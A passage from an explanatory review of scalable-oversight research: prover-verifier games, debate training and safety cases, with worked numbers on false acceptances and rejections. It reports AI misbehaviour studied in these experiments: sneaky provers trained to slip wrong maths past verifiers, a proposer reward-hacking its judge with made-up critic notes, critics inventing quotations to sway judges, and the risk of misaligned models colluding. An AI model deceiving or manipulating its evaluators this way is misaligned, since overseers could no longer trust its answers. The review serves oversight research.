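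Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural because one should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and would fail if one of them changed. That is persuasive for the 50 papers out of 99. If each judgment has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 50 are right only about 8% of the time. But the test depends only on how the subclaims combine, not on how reliable each one is. A vote of 50 to 49 is just as sensitive, yet people accept the result if the ballots are clear. If each of the 50 winning votes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being misread, all 50 are read correctly 99.5% of the time.

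Even when steps are usually reliable, a dishonest prover could misreport one ballot on purpose. Trust in a sensitive argument should then depend on whether the opponent could find the false step. In the dispute over RSA-2048, an opponent's failure to object is good evidence for the honest proof but almost none for the claim about ranges. The sensitivity test rejects both arguments without accounting for this difference.

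Li and colleagues ask whether a future protocol could use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. A designer could apply the sensitivity test only when the opponent says it couldn't have found an error. The judge would then need a way to check this claim, because an opponent rewarded for defeating the prover would make it about every long argument.

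## Training a prover to write what a weaker verifier can check

The sensitivity test and the protocols before it give the judge fixed rules. Prover-verifier games leave more of the rule design to training. A designer trains a prover and a weaker verifier together, rewarding the prover for getting its claims accepted and the verifier for ruling correctly. If training succeeds, the two models converge on a form of proof that the verifier can check.

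### How a verifier learns to reject by default

In the game that Anil and colleagues introduced, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question about an input x. The prover sees x and sends a message z, and the verifier gives each answer a probability. If y is the correct answer, the two models try to minimize these losses:

Verifier: −log p(y | x, z)

Prover: −log p("yes" | x, z)

Both want a "yes" when the claim is true, so they cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones.

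Their simplest experiment shows how a default-reject rule can emerge from these losses. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and wants the verifier to say 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if it is 0, but it can send any of several blank messages whatever the bit is. A prover with a 1 gains by sending "1", which proves its claim, while a prover with a 0 does best by sending a blank.

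Suppose both bits are equally common and provers with a 1 send the proof nine times out of ten. Then only 9% of the blanks (0.1/1.1) come from provers with a 1. A verifier trained only to predict the bit will therefore learn to answer 0 to a blank, which gives provers with a 1 even more reason to send the proof. Anil and colleagues proved that if both models keep adjusting to reduce their own losses, the verifier ends up answering 1 only when it receives "1". If the prover commits first, it learns to send only blanks, which is the "flood-the-zone" failure again.

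In training, a verifier commits to a strategy by staying the same while the prover adapts to it. Rejecting claims that lack a convincing proof does little lasting harm, because the prover learns to prove its true claims and most of the false rejections stop. If the verifier committed after seeing the problem, it could choose "always say yes" whenever the answer was "yes", which would be correct for that problem but wouldn't help it separate true claims from false ones in the next.

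A verifier can do well in training without checking anything, for example by noticing a habit of the prover that gives away false claims. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and attacked it. In one task, the verifier had to judge a claim about the color of a small plus sign hidden in an image. It could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The researchers trained the prover further against the frozen verifier, and also used an optimizer to search for messages that would fool it. On a scale where 1 means complete resistance to false claims, the verifier scored 1.0 and 0.99 in these two tests. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0 in both, even though both verifiers accepted all the true claims.

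### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their prover wrote worked solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model estimated whether each was correct. They call a solution *legible* if it is clear and easy to check.

The same prover model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the *helpful* role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the *sneaky* role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Write h(x) and s(x) for the solutions it gives to problem x in the two roles, v for the verifier's score between 0 and 1, and c for correctness (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The verifier's loss is

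½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c)] + ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c)],

where E is the average over problems, and l is zero when the score equals c and positive otherwise.

The prover gets a higher reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, whatever their scores. Among solutions that fit, a higher score brings a higher reward. A helpful prover therefore gets a higher reward for a correct solution that the verifier rejects than for a wrong one that the verifier accepts.

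Kirchner and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, the three strategies are in equilibrium exactly when the protocol is complete and sound. To see why an equilibrium must be sound, suppose some wrong solution gets a score above 0. The sneaky prover would use it, or a more convincing one, and the verifier would have a positive loss. The verifier could have avoided this loss by committing to a complete and sound strategy. By the same reasoning, the verifier must fully accept the helpful prover's correct solutions.

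The proof assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which is in doubt when the verifier is weak and the claims are hard. It also assumes that the prover can write any possible solution, which no trained model can do.

Completeness requires only that the verifier accept one correct solution per problem. It may reject correct solutions written in any other way, so the prover has to learn the form that the verifier accepts.

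### The rounds of training

The training alternates between the two models:

1. Train a new verifier on problems with known answers, using solutions from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are correct. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a new prover on other problems by reinforcement learning, assigning it one of the two roles at random each time.
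3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

Freezing the verifier lets it commit first, as the theorem requires. But the reward that worked best broke the theorem's rule that the reward must put fitting the role ahead of convincing the verifier. In practice, a solution's score can be any number. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and their scores average zero.

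| Solution | Verifier's score | Role-first reward | Reward mainly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |

The reward in the last column is −1 for any solution with a below-average score, right or wrong. This is a default-reject rule applied during training, since a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier counts as a failure. That solution gets a lower reward than the wrong solution with a score of 0.5.

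Kirchner and colleagues think the role-first reward did worse because the prover quickly developed a different style for each role, so the verifier could recognize the style without checking the mathematics. With the role-first reward, a very small model could easily tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training. With the other reward, it could do so in the early rounds but was close to guessing by the last. The researchers caution that they may not have tuned the role-first version well.

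The results also depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. Most of them come from a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and its prover wrote solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

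### Tests with people in a hurry

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct.

They then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected about 16,000 judgments. People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions as correctness-only training went on, but faster and more accurate over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. Nobody had trained the prover on human judgments, so training it with a small model had also made its solutions easier for people to check.

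The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. An early solution to a problem about lemonade sales discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later solution was for a problem in which two roommates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons, buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution miscalculated the amount as 3.25 gallons, rounded it up to four and charged them $100 each. The rest of its reasoning was sound. Not all the late errors were this subtle, and one solution listed November as having 11 days.

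People also seemed to catch fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot study with ten judges. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and the researchers call the study potentially flawed. The evidence for this decline is much weaker than the evidence that honest solutions became easier to check.

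All these results come from models of the GPT-4 generation on problems that were already fairly easy for them.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*, and it results from training one model to be both correct and easy to check.

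Training a model to write legible solutions can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose a legible model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a less legible one answers 80, and a judge rules correctly on 90% of the legible solutions but only 60% of the others. She accepts more correct answers from the legible model (54 of 60, versus 48 of 80) and fewer wrong ones (4 of 40, versus 8 of 20).

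If she instead accepted every answer without checking, she would get 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones from the more accurate model. By the break-even rule, this would be the better policy only if a false acceptance did less than about twice as much harm as a false rejection.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the tax. Their prover could reason only in the text that the verifier read, so training it to write clearly also limited how it could think. They suggest letting one model reason freely and having a second model turn the result into a proof. They also worry that rewarding a model for making its own reasoning look good could teach it to hide its intentions, and using two models would avoid this.

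### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a *solver* only to get right answers, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer, and the researchers give it the right answer so that it can avoid that one. The verifier learns to separate correct answers from wrong ones, as before.

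They prove that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. Completeness here means only that the verifier accepts the translation whenever the solver was right. The earlier definition also required the prover to answer every question correctly, so a model that made mistakes failed it even if each of its correct answers came with a perfect proof.

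Their solver and translator were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems were again grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Correct answers on the test set |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. That was nearly guaranteed, because a translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would score the same. To show that the tax is gone, the researchers would need to show that the translations are easier to check. They ran no tests with people. Their evidence is that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

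The tax is probably smaller than 22.3%, because the prover in the ordinary game wrote its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. This gap and the one at OpenAI were both measured on old models, and we can't tell from either how large the tax would be for a current model on problems it finds hard.

If the solver is wrong on 43 of 100 problems, the faithful translator also has to defend those 43 wrong answers. In training, it loses points for defending them too convincingly. Applying this penalty requires knowing which answers are wrong. Without that knowledge in use, catching wrong answers depends on whether the verifier can recognize them.

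### Provers the verifier has not met

A learned verifier is sound only against the kinds of deception it has learned to catch. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness covers only provers from the same model family as the helpful one. A designer who replaces the prover with a stronger model would have to train and test the verifier again.

The researchers tested their verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them with three different rewards, for up to 8,000 steps. The verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks after the initial round. Two of the attacks still fooled the verifier with a thousandth of the compute until the fourth round. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but the researchers describe their tests as far from complete. A prover that trains for longer or searches differently might still find an error that the verifier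 accepts.

A default-reject rule protects the overseer when the prover fails to convince the verifier, but not when a wrong solution convinces the verifier by exploiting a weakness in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a model do the checking in their protocol only if there is a known limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the prover does. In their simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, a second language model acted as the verifier and rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was instructed to defend. But the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest only for some combinations of task and model pair.

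Training the verifier in these games also requires problems with known answers, whereas overseers most need help with claims whose truth they can't establish. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

The method also trains a model to deceive. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that provers trained to mislead a verifier could also learn to manipulate people. In the OpenAI experiments, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model given different prompts, so anyone who deployed the helpful prover would also deploy the sneaky one. A designer could avoid this by training them as separate models.

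### Average errors and worst cases

Training usually reduces a verifier's average error, but soundness concerns its worst case. Suppose one verifier errs at random 1% of the time, and another errs only by always accepting one particular false claim out of 1,000. The second has the lower average error, but repeating the check can't remove its error.

Hammond and Adam-Day show that the link between equilibrium and sound proofs in the game of Anil and colleagues depends on restrictions on the players. Without them, reaching the equilibrium can be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a valid proof protocol, even when one exists. Their own game restores the link by making the verifier minimize the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones. It also lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds, which extends the theory from problems in NP, covered by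 a single message from the prover, to PSPACE, the class covered by the 2018 debate theorem.

Worst-case error is hard to train on because the worst case may not be in the data. Hammond and Adam-Day propose an adversary that chooses the problems on which the verifier does worst. They also propose updating the prover much faster than the verifier, to let the verifier commit first. Their experiments don't use the most advanced of these methods, so they test the theory only loosely.

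In the main experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince GPT-4o-mini that programs were correct. Half of the programs had a subtle bug, with a median change of seven characters. The verifier's accuracy improved the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, in two protocols: one where it questioned a single prover, and one where it questioned two provers that could not communicate with each other. The researchers also ran each trained system ten times per program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these failures than the lone verifier, and the protocol with two non-communicating provers had the fewest.

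The experiment also showed how training can make a verifier too strict. The lone verifier and the one judging debates accepted few programs to begin with, and the researchers fine-tuned them only on runs that ended in a correct ruling. Suppose a verifier sees 50 correct and 50 faulty programs, accepts five of the correct ones and rejects everything else. It has made 55 correct rulings, and 50 of them (91%) are rejections. Training on those examples teaches it to reject even more.

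Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing some of the verifier's rulings with the right answers, and did so less often as training went on. This improved every protocol on the worst-case measure. It also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the original 11% advantage may have come from comparing the protocols with a poorly trained baseline.

### How many mistakes it takes to learn soundness

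In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study how a verifier can learn to check reasoning step by step when the prover adapts to it. After each ruling, an expert tells the verifier where the first faulty step was, if there was one. The designer sets a limit on false acceptances, and the verifier tries to make as few mistakes as possible without exceeding it.

If the verifier is allowed no false acceptances, it must reject every step it isn't certain about. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of step and exactly one is invalid, but the verifier doesn't know which. It may have to reject each of the 999 valid kinds once before it knows them all. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until the expert points out the invalid kind, and it never rejects a valid step. Balcan and colleagues prove that one extra false acceptance can prevent arbitrarily many false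 rejections. Whether allowing it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single bad step could do.

False rejections matter less when the prover can try again. Suppose a prover has a 10% chance of getting each step right and needs ten correct steps in a row. Without a verifier, it succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 50 tries per step, it completes a correct argument about 95% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejects half of the correct steps, the prover still succeeds about 94% of the time with up to 100 tries per step.

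False acceptances do more harm when the prover can try repeatedly. If the prover produces nine wrong steps for every correct one, and the verifier accepts every correct step but also 1% of wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted steps are wrong. An argument of ten accepted steps then contains an error about 58% of the time. This assumes the verifier's errors are random, and a prover that learned which wrong steps pass would get more of them accepted.

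Balcan and colleagues also find that the verifier should learn from the reasoning the prover produces in response to the verifier's own rulings. A verifier that learns only from recordings of an expert checking the prover can wrongly accept many more steps, because after it wrongly rejects a step, the prover may respond with a kind of argument that never appeared in the recordings. The designer therefore needs either an expert to mark errors during training or a set of correct solutions complete enough to replace the expert.

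### Keeping the verifier fixed

When a provably sound verifier exists, the designer can train the prover alone. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call the trained prover a *self-proving model* in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The verifier is an ordinary program that is provably sound even against a prover that has read its code.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model proves this by also giving −1 and 3, since 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier confirms the sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that claimed the answer was 3 could not find such a pair, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

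Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In one method, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has accepted. In another, it makes its own attempts and learns from those the verifier accepts, which works only if some attempts pass at the start. In a third, the proofs it imitates also include intermediate steps of the calculation. The model writes these steps before its proof, and the system removes them before the verifier checks the proof.

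| Training | Correct | Proved | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Imitating proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Imitating proofs, then learning from its own attempts | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The verifier in this example never accepts a wrong answer, so every proved answer is correct and the last column gives the false rejections. These fall from 38.5% to 2.6%, although the share of correct answers barely changes. The number of correct answers that a default-reject rule turns away therefore depends heavily on how well the prover has learned to write proofs, as well as on its ability to find correct answers. Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Like a solver with a translator, the best version could reason outside the text that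 the verifier read.

The guarantee for wrong answers holds for every input, but the 96% is an average over the kind of inputs used in training. On unfamiliar inputs, the model might prove far fewer of its answers. The user would then see more rejections, but not more false acceptances.

Each task needs its own verifier, and in these experiments each task also had its own model. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an application of their second method. The checks used in that kind of training are often weaker than the one for common divisors. A program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on other inputs, so a reward based on those tests doesn't provide the same guarantee.

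## Training with a critic and checking both kinds of error

Few claims can be verified as reliably as those about common divisors, and a prover trained on a less reliable judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A critic should make this harder, but training also rewards the critic for getting correct answers rejected.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to defend assigned answers. Their judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the versions from before self-play. Training a lone consultant made no difference. But the judge did about as well when it read two opposing consultants that couldn't see each other's arguments, so the benefit may have come from hearing both sides rather than from refutation. Because the debaters didn't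 choose their answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches an AI to give correct ones.

### DeepMind's experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge model solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

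Each debate has three steps:

1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the training run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest.

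If six of the eight votes favor the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them in this setup only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another directly on the right answers. The second gives a rough upper limit on what training on the judge's verdicts could achieve.

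| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on test problems | Accuracy later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stays about the same |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Stays about the same |

The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, or about 45%. The gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the last column more important. A designer without answers to check against can't tell when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training there.

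Without a critic, the proposer learned to approve its own work in comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of these solutions was to a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first, and counted 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might receive it later in the afternoon. The solution also included the remark "Easy win" and made-up notes from a critic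 who "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it.

The proposer trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Unlike the small models in the first test of prover-estimator debate, it clearly learned from its rewards, so the experiment gives some evidence of the behavior those incentives produce.

Two simpler remedies that didn't use a critic failed. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than the baseline's. Short steps are easier to check, but they don't help much if the judge doesn't check them carefully.

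Kenton and colleagues also started some runs by prompting the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the error. Training overrode the prompt, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has only been prompted to.

### When the critic fools the judge

The word limit on critiques was essential. In preliminary runs without it, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. This is probably because correct and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward when the judge rejects nearly everything, which leaves the proposer little to learn from.

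Telling the critic to be honest didn't prevent this kind of behavior. The standard prompt's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticize only errors that changed the answer. With this prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to attack.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton see the critic's advantage as partly desirable. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will survive whatever the critic says, so the proposer bears a heavy burden of proof. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also plan to discard the critic after training and use only the proposer's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer learns to be correct. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts.

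In practice, the critic pointed out some real mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say this doesn't inspire confidence. They worry that a limit strict enough to stop such tactics may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. In one debate, 100 words were enough to show that the proposer had calculated a minimum at a value the variables could never take, but a flaw that takes a page to explain would get through.

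The judge's task also makes valid criticism less useful, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and an answer can be right even if the reasoning is flawed. Once the critic has exposed a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is still right.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues separated a critic's ability to recognize correct solutions from its ability to convince the judge. They trained critics with rewards based on the right answers. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so fairly well, but those rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critics to learn from.

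Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, its accuracy with the weak judge was nearly the same as with the normal judge and no reply.

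Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 experiment, in which critics exploited the judge more severely. That experiment used easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B as proposer and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate in every run, and under this judge it did better with a critic than without one. But in the longer debate, where the critic spoke last, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Each setup had only one run, so the comparison is uncertain.

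A proposer can keep improving under such a judge because training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favors correctness. The same judge would be of little use for deciding which answers to accept after training.

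### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied *best-of-N selection*, a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model writes N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger N more strongly favors the qualities the judge scores highly, which imitates some of the effect of training without changing the model.

The researchers used 28 questions from three areas: programming, grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They chose questions that the proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got right at most 60% of the time. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions, with 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged the results, and the researchers could calculate what would happen if either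 side chose its most successful arguments.

On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and a rebuttal again helped. On the Lean proofs, a critic helped, but a rebuttal made the proposer win more often while being right less often, so more rounds don't reliably make a protocol safer.

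Debate improved results on programming and puzzles more than letting the proposer think for longer did, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more.

Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimizing both sides. Selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. This suggests that several independent critiques may be more useful than one very persuasive one.

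This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which critics that weren't trained alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic. One possible explanation is that best-of-N only selects from answers the proposer already writes, so the proposer can't learn a new trick, such as impersonating the judge, and use it on every question. A fixed critic may handle familiar errors well enough but fall behind a proposer that keeps learning. Neither result is strong enough to settle this, because DeepMind's runs were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment's estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

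One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. A program had to predict the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. A weak critique found no input on which the program failed, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique claimed that for three points in a row, starting from the middle, the answer should be 4 but the program gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

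The program was indeed wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The first move reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on average. A judge this easily convinced by a specific number might also believe a wrong number offered against a correct program.

### How to assess a protocol

These experiments show two ways in which training can corrupt a judge. The proposer can learn to get wrong answers accepted, or the critic can learn to get correct answers rejected. A designer can look for both with questions whose answers are known but which training never uses:

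1. Before training, measure how accurately the judge and the critic each classify answers on their own, and how accurately the judge does so after hearing the critic.
2. At regular intervals during training, let the current proposer and critic debate these questions, and count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
3. Compare the proposer's reward with its accuracy.
4. Count the questions that the proposer could answer correctly but for which it got no correct answer accepted.

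The first step could avoid a failed training run. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone. A designer should also try several sets of instructions for the judge. Instructions that lower the judge's score without a critic can exaggerate the critic's benefit, which happened in one of Elasky and colleagues' tests.

The need for the second step is clearest when two protocols are equally accurate. Suppose each judges 1,000 answers, half of them correct.

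| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 490 | 390 |
| False rejections | 10 | 110 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 390 | 490 |
| False acceptances | 110 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 97.5% |
| Loss if a false acceptance costs 9 and a false rejection costs 1 | 1,000 | 200 |

If false acceptances are nine times as harmful as false rejections, protocol A does five times as much damage as protocol B. The reverse is true if false rejections are nine times as harmful as false acceptances.

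A more sophisticated measure can hide the same difference. Kenton and colleagues track the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one that guesses. Write TP for correct answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for false acceptances and FN for false rejections. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

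This measure is 0.78 for both protocols. It falls when either player exploits the judge, so it is good for detecting exploitation, but the designer needs the separate counts to tell which player is responsible.

| | Proposer exploits the judge | Critic exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | Rises | Falls |
| False acceptances | Rise | May fall |
| False rejections | May fall | Rise |
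| Proposer's accuracy | Falls after a peak | May rise for a time or collapse |

Suppose a proposer is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so the proposer wins 72% of the time. Later in training, the proposer is right only 60% of the time, but the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The proposer now wins 93% of the time, so anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

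When two players compete, the reward can also stay level while both change. Kenton and colleagues therefore had proposers face critics from slightly earlier and later in training. If later proposers do better against the same critic, the proposer is still learning. In their main experiment, both players seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, and neither appeared to be cycling between strategies.

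Measuring a low rate of false acceptances takes many questions. As with spot checks, the judge has to reject 299 independent wrong answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of them. A proposer that is right 90% of the time would need about 2,990 questions to produce that many wrong answers. Several attempts at one question don't count as independent, because they often contain the same mistake. The wrong answers should also come from the current proposer, since the judge may easily catch an earlier proposer's errors.

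The fourth step also catches true claims that the prover no longer makes. Suppose a model could solve 700 of 1,000 problems before training. After training, it submits 500 answers and abstains on the rest, and the judge accepts 450 correct answers. The judge rejected at most 50 answers, but at least 250 true claims are missing.

All of this requires known answers, which the most important tasks lack. For these, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the right answers. This would reveal some of the training judge's mistakes, but not any that the two judges share.

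Success on questions with known answers may also fail to carry over to questions without them. In DeepMind's experiments, the ability to convince the judge transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The researchers' explanation is that the same weakness in a judge may be exploitable on many questions, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a proposer that learns a trick on a few badly judged tasks could use it on many others.

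### What an accepted claim can be relied on for

Under DeepMind's plan, users would see only the proposer's answer, without a critic or a verdict. Even at its best, the proposer trained with a critic was wrong on about a quarter of the test problems. A user whose break-even rule requires 90% confidence could not accept those answers without another check.

If the designer keeps the judge and critic in use, how much users can rely on an accepted claim depends partly on what share of all the claims are true. In the table above, 97.5% of the answers that protocol B accepts are correct. If the questions become harder and only one answer in ten is correct, but the error rates stay the same, B accepts 78 correct answers and 18 wrong ones out of every 1,000 answers. Only 81% of the answers it accepts are then correct. For protocol A, the figure falls to 33%.

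Keeping the debate running also helps only if the two AIs compete. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could work together to fool the judge. They suggest training the models to debate before they are inclined to collude, then sometimes running full debates once the models are in use to catch bad behavior.

A developer who wants to rely on the system as a whole needs a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that infers a model's honesty from its success in debate. This safety case needs a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, so it relies on prover-estimator debate, which in turn needs stable arguments. It also holds only if human input, or a simulation of it, rewards correct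 answers reliably enough on the questions the judge will face.

The DeepMind results cast doubt on this last assumption, because a judge that favors long critiques doesn't reliably reward correct answers. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes this line of work for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI safety cases have mostly justified a finished system at deployment. Following the older practice for a debate protocol would mean remeasuring both error rates whenever the developer changes the prover, the judge or the kind of question.

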